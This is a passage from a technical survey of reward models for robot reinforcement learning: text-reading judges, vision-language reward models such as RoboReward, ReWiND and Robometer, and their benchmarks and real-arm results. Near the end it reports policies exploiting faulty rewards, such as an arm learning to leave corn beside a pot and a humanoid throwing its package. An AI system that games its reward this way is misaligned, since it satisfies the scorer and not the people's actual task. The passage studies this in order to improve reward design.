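The result comes from one task and five seeds, and the landing rate varied enormously between seeds. Yu had planned to run more seeds only if at least 80% of episodes ended in a landing, so the experiment stopped at five. The method also needs several rollouts from exactly the same starting state. That is easy in a simulator that can be reset, but with a physical robot someone would have to put everything back in place each time.

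### Why every episode of the first pilot crashed

Before the first pilot, Yu checked that the judge could recognise the new requirement. It chose a landing on the left over one on the right 98% of the time. In the pilot, however, every policy crashed in every episode throughout training.

The check had covered the distinction that mattered to the user, but an untrained policy almost never lands, so early in training the judge mostly has to compare crashes. The first descriptions gave neither the lander's velocity nor whether its legs were touching the ground. A lander that almost touched down safely could therefore get the same description as one that hit the ground at full speed, so the policy got no credit for slowing down.

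The improved descriptions included up to five snapshots of the lander's position, velocity, tilt and leg contact, plus its condition just before the end. The judge's accuracy rose from 74% to 78% on clearly different crashes and stayed at 53% on nearly equal ones. The four-point gain is small compared with the change in behaviour, and with five seeds per version, chance may also have contributed.

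Errors on near-ties can do little harm. When Yu reversed about 25% of the perfect labels on ordinary LunarLander, the score fell only from 262 to 258 if the errors were concentrated on near-ties, but to 70 if they were spread over all pairs. Early LunarLeft training was harder than the near-tie test because most pairs were nearly equal failures and the judge also got about a fifth of the clearly different crashes wrong. The critic raised the score from 70 to 259 when errors were spread over all pairs. The LunarLeft runs did not use the critic, so it would be worth trying with a real judge.

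Tu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Online Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-augmented Feedback from Large Language Model*, had the same difficulty with a simulated robot arm. On a button-pressing task, GPT-4o-mini labelled only 58.2% of pairs correctly. Asking about each pair in both orders and discarding contradictory answers raised this to 64.8%. They then had the model write an imaginary, more successful version of the better rollout, as a list of positions, and added it to the training data as the winner of a new pair. Accuracy on real pairs rose to 72.3%, partly because the policy improved and produced rollouts that were easier to tell apart. The imaginary rollouts didn't have to obey physics, because they were used only to train a reward model.

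### Expertise in the description

The failed pilot shows that replacing a reward with a written description still requires expert knowledge. The person who writes the description has to know that velocity and leg contact matter in a landing, just as a reward designer does. The hand-written LunarLander reward, for example, gave 10 points for each leg on the ground.

Writing a description is still easier in one respect, because the writer chooses which facts to include but does not have to decide how many points each is worth. For the box and the cup, the text would need to give the positions of the box and the mark and whether the cup is upright. Like reward code, though, the text can include only what the simulator tracks.

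A judge may return confident verdicts even when the description omits information it needs. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) inserted faults into the work of a simulated customer-support agent. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that was given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the faultless runs just as often because their text was identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught every such fault and raised no false alarms in 100 faultless runs.

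Anyone training a policy this way should therefore test the judge on rollouts from an untrained policy, as well as on good and bad versions of the finished behaviour. If the judge cannot rank clear failures correctly, the description probably needs more facts. Another option, which Yu did not test, is to use the ordinary reward to teach the policy to land, then add the judge for the extra requirement.

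### Changing the wording or the terrain

A requirement written in words is easy to change. Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained simulated traffic lights on comparisons by GPT-4.1-nano. Under instructions to treat both directions equally, traffic flowed almost equally in both. North–south traffic's share of the flow rose to 58% when the instructions gave it priority because of buses, and to 77% when they mentioned possible emergency vehicles. These shifts required no change to any weight, but no one could have predicted their sizes from the wording.

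Here too, the description contained expert knowledge. A hand-written template turned the sensor readings into sentences and added the number of vehicles that had passed and the carbon they had emitted, the two quantities the policy was meant to balance. The researchers discarded the 44% of pairs for which the model's judgment was uncertain. A conventional weighted reward, chosen from nine settings, still produced slightly lower emissions.

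The same prompts can also work in several environments. In *MAPL*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) used one set of prompts to train a simulated four-legged Go2 robot to walk on flat ground, hills, stairs and obstacles. GPT-5-mini compared rollouts separately for speed, stability and smoothness, and a reward model learned from its choices. The resulting policies tracked the commanded speed about as well as, or better than, policies trained on an expert's reward. Reward code that a language model wrote from the same prompts did worse, but it was not improved through a search like EUREKA's.

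The judge seems to do better when asked about each quality separately. It agreed with the matching part of the expert's reward on 88% of pairs for speed, 76% for stability and 98% for smoothness. When asked one overall question, it agreed with the whole reward on only 63% of pairs. These figures are not strictly comparable, because weighing three qualities against each other is harder than judging one.

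Splitting the judgement into separate scores for speed, stability and smoothness means that someone must again choose weights to combine them into one reward. Chen and colleagues set the weights by hand and gave smoothness two and a half times as much weight on stairs and obstacles as on flat ground and hills. They found that the exact values mattered little as long as speed and stability counted for more than smoothness. The prompts carried over between terrains for one robot in one simulator. The stability prompt specifies a height that the body should stay close to, so at least that prompt would have to change for a larger robot.

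## Reward models that watch video and read the instruction

Reward code and text descriptions both depend on simulator variables, but a vision-language model can work from camera images instead. This matters most on a physical robot, where no variable records how neatly a towel is folded. RDA and ROOT use such models to revise reward code, but they can also supply the reward itself.

### Four ways to get a reward from images

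The earliest approach measures how well an image matches a sentence. One network turns a picture or video into a list of numbers, another does the same for the instruction, and their training gives matching pairs similar lists. The reward is the similarity of the two lists:

$$r = \frac{f(\text{video}) \cdot g(\text{instruction})}{\lVert f(\text{video})\rVert\,\lVert g(\text{instruction})\rVert}$$

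RoboCLIP, from 2023, computed rewards from video and an instruction using a network trained on instructional videos. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested it in *ReWiND* on 17 tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated manipulation. For each task, they collected failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts and checked whether the rewards ranked them correctly. The rank correlation was 0.00, no better than chance. Lee and colleagues explain in their paper on the Reward Design Agent that a single similarity score makes quite different failures look alike.

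Another approach is to ask a vision-language model which of two images is closer to the goal. RL-VLM-F (2024) does this with the last frames of two rollouts, then trains a smaller reward model on the answers. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison step with GPT-5 mini on videos of real robots. When the two rollouts attempted the same task with different success, GPT-5 mini chose correctly 55.5% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

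A third approach is to estimate progress. In a successful demonstration with $T$ frames, frame $t$ gets the label $t/T$, and a network learns to predict this label from the frames so far and the instruction. No manual labeling is needed. But if every training video shows a success, the network can learn to predict that progress rises with time, whatever the robot does.

ReWiND counters this by playing part of a video backwards. If a robot reaches for a cup and the video then reverses, the robot appears to have dropped the cup, so the labels fall during the reversed part. Rewinding raised the rank correlation on failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts from 0.56 to 0.82.

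Finally, a model can watch a whole rollout and score it directly, for example from 1 to 5.

### How RoboReward turns successes into failures

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, first tested which kind of score works best for training. They fine-tuned an existing vision-language model on three simulated manipulation tasks and used its scores to train policies. Progress scores, whether continuous or limited to five levels, worked nearly as well as the simulator's own success signal. Learned yes-or-no scores did clearly worse. The more accurate the reward model, the better the policy, with a correlation of 0.83. The team had tuned these reward models on the same simulated tasks, so the experiment shows that accuracy matters but doesn't test the general models they released later.

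To train a general model they needed videos of failures, which are scarce because most robot datasets consist of demonstrations. They made their own:

1. They took up to 1,200 successful episodes from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, a large pool of robot demonstrations, and gave each the top score of 5. They added RoboArena, a set of real policy tests in which people had scored both successes and failures.
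2. For each successful video, GPT-5 mini described what happened and planned new instructions that the same video would fail to satisfy. Another model wrote them out. If the robot put a pepper in a pot, "clean the pot on the stove" would score 1, and putting the pepper on a shelf would earn partial credit.
3. They also cut successful videos short and kept the original instruction.
4. GPT-5 mini checked every new label against a written scale and discarded those that didn't fit.

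This reverses the hindsight relabelling of Andrychowicz and colleagues, which turned failures into successes. The new method produced 45,072 training examples, which the team used to fine-tune the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, an open model.

Including the artificial failures in training reduced the 4B model's average error on the team's benchmark from 1.45 to 0.85 points on the five-point scale. The version trained without them did worse than the model before fine-tuning, whose error was 1.03. That version still learned from RoboArena's mix of successes and failures, but every Open X-Embodiment video it saw was a success. On RoboArena's test videos, the artificial failures made almost no difference (0.81 with them, 0.80 without), so some of the overall gain may come from testing on the same kind of artificial failure that the model saw in training.

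### Scores of 22 models

The benchmark has 2,831 examples. One person checked each example and rejected any whose score the video didn't justify. None of the test instructions appears in the training data, but every dataset in the test also supplied training examples, so the benchmark tests new tasks and wordings much more than new robots.

| Model | Average error, all datasets | Error on RoboArena |
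|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B, in last place | 1.607 | 1.443 |

If all five scores were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2, which would beat four of the 22 models. All the models except the two RoboReward models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is weak evidence about the best models available now.

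GPT-5 mini's second place is hard to interpret because the model helped write and check the artificial failures, and the human checkers saw its reasoning when deciding whether to accept a label. On RoboArena, where people assigned the scores independently, it was slightly less accurate than the untrained Qwen3-VL 8B.

The averages also hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Robot | Qwen3-VL 8B | RoboReward 8B | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3 Pro |
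|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCSD Pick Place | xArm | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| UCSD Kitchen | xArm | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.24 |
| Berkeley Autolab | UR5 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Stanford HYDRA | Franka | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Austin VIOLA | Franka | 0.70 | 1.20 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| UTokyo bimanual | Two xArms | 1.09 | 1.39 | 1.59 | 1.79 |

RoboReward 8B is almost perfect on one xArm dataset and off by nearly a point on another from the same university. On the last two datasets, fine-tuning made the model worse. Both had fewer than 170 training examples, but that doesn't fully explain the decline, because the error stayed below 0.5 on two other datasets with fewer than 170. Each of these test sets has at most 100 videos, but someone with a new robot still can't infer the model's accuracy from the average.

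### Training a real arm on the scores

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues then used the 8B model to improve policies on a physical WidowX arm. They started from a policy that had learned from demonstrations to turn random noise into actions. Reinforcement learning changed only the noise the policy received. The reward was a single score at the end of each episode. Each success rate below comes from 20 trials.

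| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

This is a strong result for a model trained on neither the tasks nor the scenes, though its training data included thousands of videos of the same type of arm. With so few trials, the gaps between RoboReward and the human labels could be partly due to chance.

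Gemini Robotics-ER, a model that Google built for robotics, made basic mistakes. It gave 5 out of 5 to a rollout in which the drawer stayed shut, and only 2 to another in which the drawer opened. When the researchers asked it to describe the first video, it said that the gripper closed around the handle and pulled. The model seems to recognise the objects and then fill in a typical ending.

### What happens when the task, scene or robot changes

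The RoboReward paper gives no score for familiar tasks, so readers can't tell how much accuracy the model loses on new ones. ReWiND and Robometer test this better. *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) adds a test in a simulator that its models had not seen.

| Model and measure | What was new | Familiar setting | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues: correlation with time | Tasks; same simulator and robot | 1.00 | 0.79 |
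| RoboReward 8B, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues: average error (lower is better) | Instructions; same datasets | Not reported | 0.665 |
| Robometer, Liang and colleagues: correlation with time | Scenes, cameras and some robots | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Robometer: ranking of rollouts (Kendall's tau) | The same | Not reported | 0.64 |
| Large Reward Models, Wu and colleagues: policy success | Simulator and tasks | Not reported | 58.9%, from 55.6% |

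"Correlation with time" measures whether the predicted reward rises steadily during a successful video.

ReWiND learned from 20 Meta-World tasks with five demonstrations each, plus a subset of Open X-Embodiment. The new tasks used for testing looked similar but needed different movements, such as closing a door instead of opening it. When Zhang and colleagues also reworded the instructions ("shut the door" for "close the door"), the average correlation was 0.74. Much of that robustness came from training on paraphrases generated by a language model, since the correlation was 0.52 without them.

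Policies trained on ReWiND's reward reached a typical success rate of 79% on eight new tasks, about twice that of the best alternative. On a physical two-armed robot, an hour of training raised average success over five tasks from 12% to 68%. The tasks included one in heavy clutter, one with a new spatial arrangement and one that referred to a "fruit-colored object". A person still had to signal each success and reset the scene.

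ReWiND also needs demonstrations of other tasks in the same setting. Without them, its rank correlation on failed, nearly successful and successful rollouts fell from 0.82 to 0.18. The reward model can therefore handle a new instruction in a familiar setting, but it is still domain-specific.

Robometer is meant to work without those local demonstrations. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 4B on over a million videos from 21 types of robot, together with videos of people. The model learns to estimate progress from videos of successful attempts. It learns from failures mainly by judging which of two videos shows the better attempt, so nobody has to decide how far a failed attempt got. The team tested it on videos from three universities, with scenes and camera positions that were not in the training data.

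The correlations of 0.92 and 0.94 overstate generalisation because the measure is too easy. A version of Robometer trained only on progress scored 0.93 in the new scenes, yet its tau for ranking rollouts from failed to partly successful to successful was only 0.31. The full model's tau was 0.64, which means it ordered about 82% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. RoboReward's two models scored 0.50 and 0.47 on the same test.

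Liang and colleagues could not measure how much ranking worsens from familiar to unfamiliar scenes, because their test videos of familiar scenes contained only simulated failures. RoboFAC, a separate dataset of robot failures, provides an indirect estimate. Robometer's tau on it was 0.44 before fine-tuning on that dataset and 0.80 after, so the unfamiliar setting probably lowered its score a lot.

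The type of robot explains little of the variation. Robometer's tau was 0.87 for the SO-101, a small arm, and 0.57 for the Trossen arms, neither of which appeared in its training data. For the Franka arm, which is very common in the training data, tau was 0.57 in one laboratory and 0.63 in another. The ready-made vision-language model seems to matter much more. When the team trained an enlarged version of ReWiND's small network on the same million videos, its tau in the new scenes was 0.01.

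### Three rewards from one model

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B into three reward models. The first compares the current frame with an earlier one and returns +1 or −1. The second estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and the third predicts whether the task is complete. The training videos came from 24 sources: 20 robot datasets, two datasets of people handling objects and two simulators. All the labels came from the order of the frames, with no human-labelled failures.

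The test used ManiSkill3, a third simulator. PPO refined a policy that already succeeded 55.6% of the time, and the reward model scored the scene every ten steps. Success rose to 58.9% with the progress reward, 57.0% with the completion reward and 56.6% with the comparison reward. Adding all three together gave 55.3%, no improvement. The simulator's own reward reached only 60.7%, a gain of about five points, and the progress reward achieved about two-thirds of that. These gains are small and the researchers trained only one policy per reward, so a second run could easily change the order.

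The progress estimates are rough. On held-out videos, their average error was 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, while always answering 0.5 would give an error of 0.27 if the eleven possible labels were equally common. But a constant answer would be useless as a reward, and on rollouts from the starting policy the model agreed with the simulator's signals on 80% of pairs. This suggests that a reward model can help a policy improve even when it is badly calibrated.

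In the same experiment, RoboReward 8B lowered success to 53.4%, while Robometer raised it to 57.4%. The comparison puts RoboReward at a disadvantage because its designers built it to score finished episodes, not to give feedback every ten steps. Each of the three teams found its own model to be the best.

Wu and colleagues also tried the progress model on two physical robots, without reinforcement learning. They recorded 60 rollouts per task, scored them with the model, and trained the policy to imitate the better ones. Success rose on all four tasks, for example from 47% to 62% for opening a drawer. When Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning scored the rollouts instead, success on the drawer fell to 18%, so poor scoring can make a policy worse. But for pulling a tissue from a box, success rose from 8% to 95% with Qwen3-VL's scores and to 88% with the fine-tuned model's.

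### The case for and against replacing reward code

Lee and colleagues object that large reward models take a lot of computation to run in parallel simulations and are hard to correct. In *Large Reward Models*, one progress score took 0.36 seconds on a graphics card, and one comparison took about seven seconds because the model first wrote out its reasoning. Scoring 4,000 parallel simulations once at 0.36 seconds each would take 24 minutes if one card handled them one at a time. Reward code does the same job in a tiny fraction of a second. Batching and extra cards would reduce the difference, but reward code would still be faster.

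A reward model's speed matters much less on a physical robot, which is slow anyway. RoboReward needs one score per episode. Liang and colleagues had Robometer add its rewards to the stored experience afterwards, so the robot didn't have to wait, and the 10,000-step run took about 40 minutes. A video model also doesn't need EUREKA's compute-heavy search over dozens of rewards, though someone has to train it first.

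Errors are a more serious objection, because a policy learns to repeat whatever the model wrongly rewards. In one of Liang and colleagues' experiments, a Franka arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put on the lid. RoboReward 4B often gave the maximum reward when the corn landed near the pot, and the trained policy kept dropping it in various parts of the dish rack. Success stayed at 20% with RoboReward 4B but rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer.

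In a simpler task, moving a bowl, RoboReward signaled success 51 times during training and was wrong 45 times, often because the arm had moved some other object. The policy's success rate still rose from 20% to 55%. Robometer signaled success 18 times, always correctly, and its policy reached 85%. This suggests that better training on failures can remove many of the errors, but the evidence is one run on one task.

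Policies exploit reward code too, as the humanoid that threw its package did, but a person who finds the fault in the code can change a line and test it on a few states. With a video model, the first thing to try is a more detailed instruction. In one example, Robometer's progress estimate for making coffee stalled when the instruction was brief, but rose properly when the instruction spelled out the steps. If rewording fails, the remaining option is usually more training. Liang and colleagues found that adapting a small part of Robometer on a single graphics card worked almost as well on RoboFAC as retraining all of it, but this used a dataset of about 11,000 rollouts. Retraining can also introduce a new error elsewhere, as it did for RoboReward on Austin VIOLA.

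The main argument for video is that it is available outside a simulator. Liang and colleagues point out that reward code usually relies on exact state information that is hard to get there. Supporters of code can answer that only the reward needs those variables. DrEureka trained its policies in simulation, where the variables exist, and the robot then ran without them. This approach works well for walking but less well for towels and tissues, which are hard to simulate. It also doesn't let a robot keep learning from its own mistakes on the job.

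Reward models that watch video can miss information the camera doesn't capture. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer can't directly sense contact forces or how secure a grasp is, whereas code in a simulator can often read them. ReWiND gave poor rewards to a successful demonstration of two arms scrubbing a plate, probably in part because the sponge was hidden from view.

A model that reads the instruction may still not enforce all of it. RoboReward scores the final state, so a package thrown onto the goal could earn 5 out of 5 even if the instruction was to push it gently. ReWiND, Robometer and the progress model in *Large Reward Models* learn mostly how close a task is to completion. None of the four papers tests whether a policy trained on these rewards meets a requirement about how the task is done, such as keeping both hands on the package.

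For a simulated task with good variables, reward code is still the better choice for training, and a video model can check the result. On a physical robot without such variables, a video model may be the only practical source of frequent reward. Like a judge that reads text, the model is worth testing first, on rollouts from that robot that include near misses and attempts with the wrong object. If it gives full reward when the corn is beside the pot, the policy will probably learn to leave the corn there.
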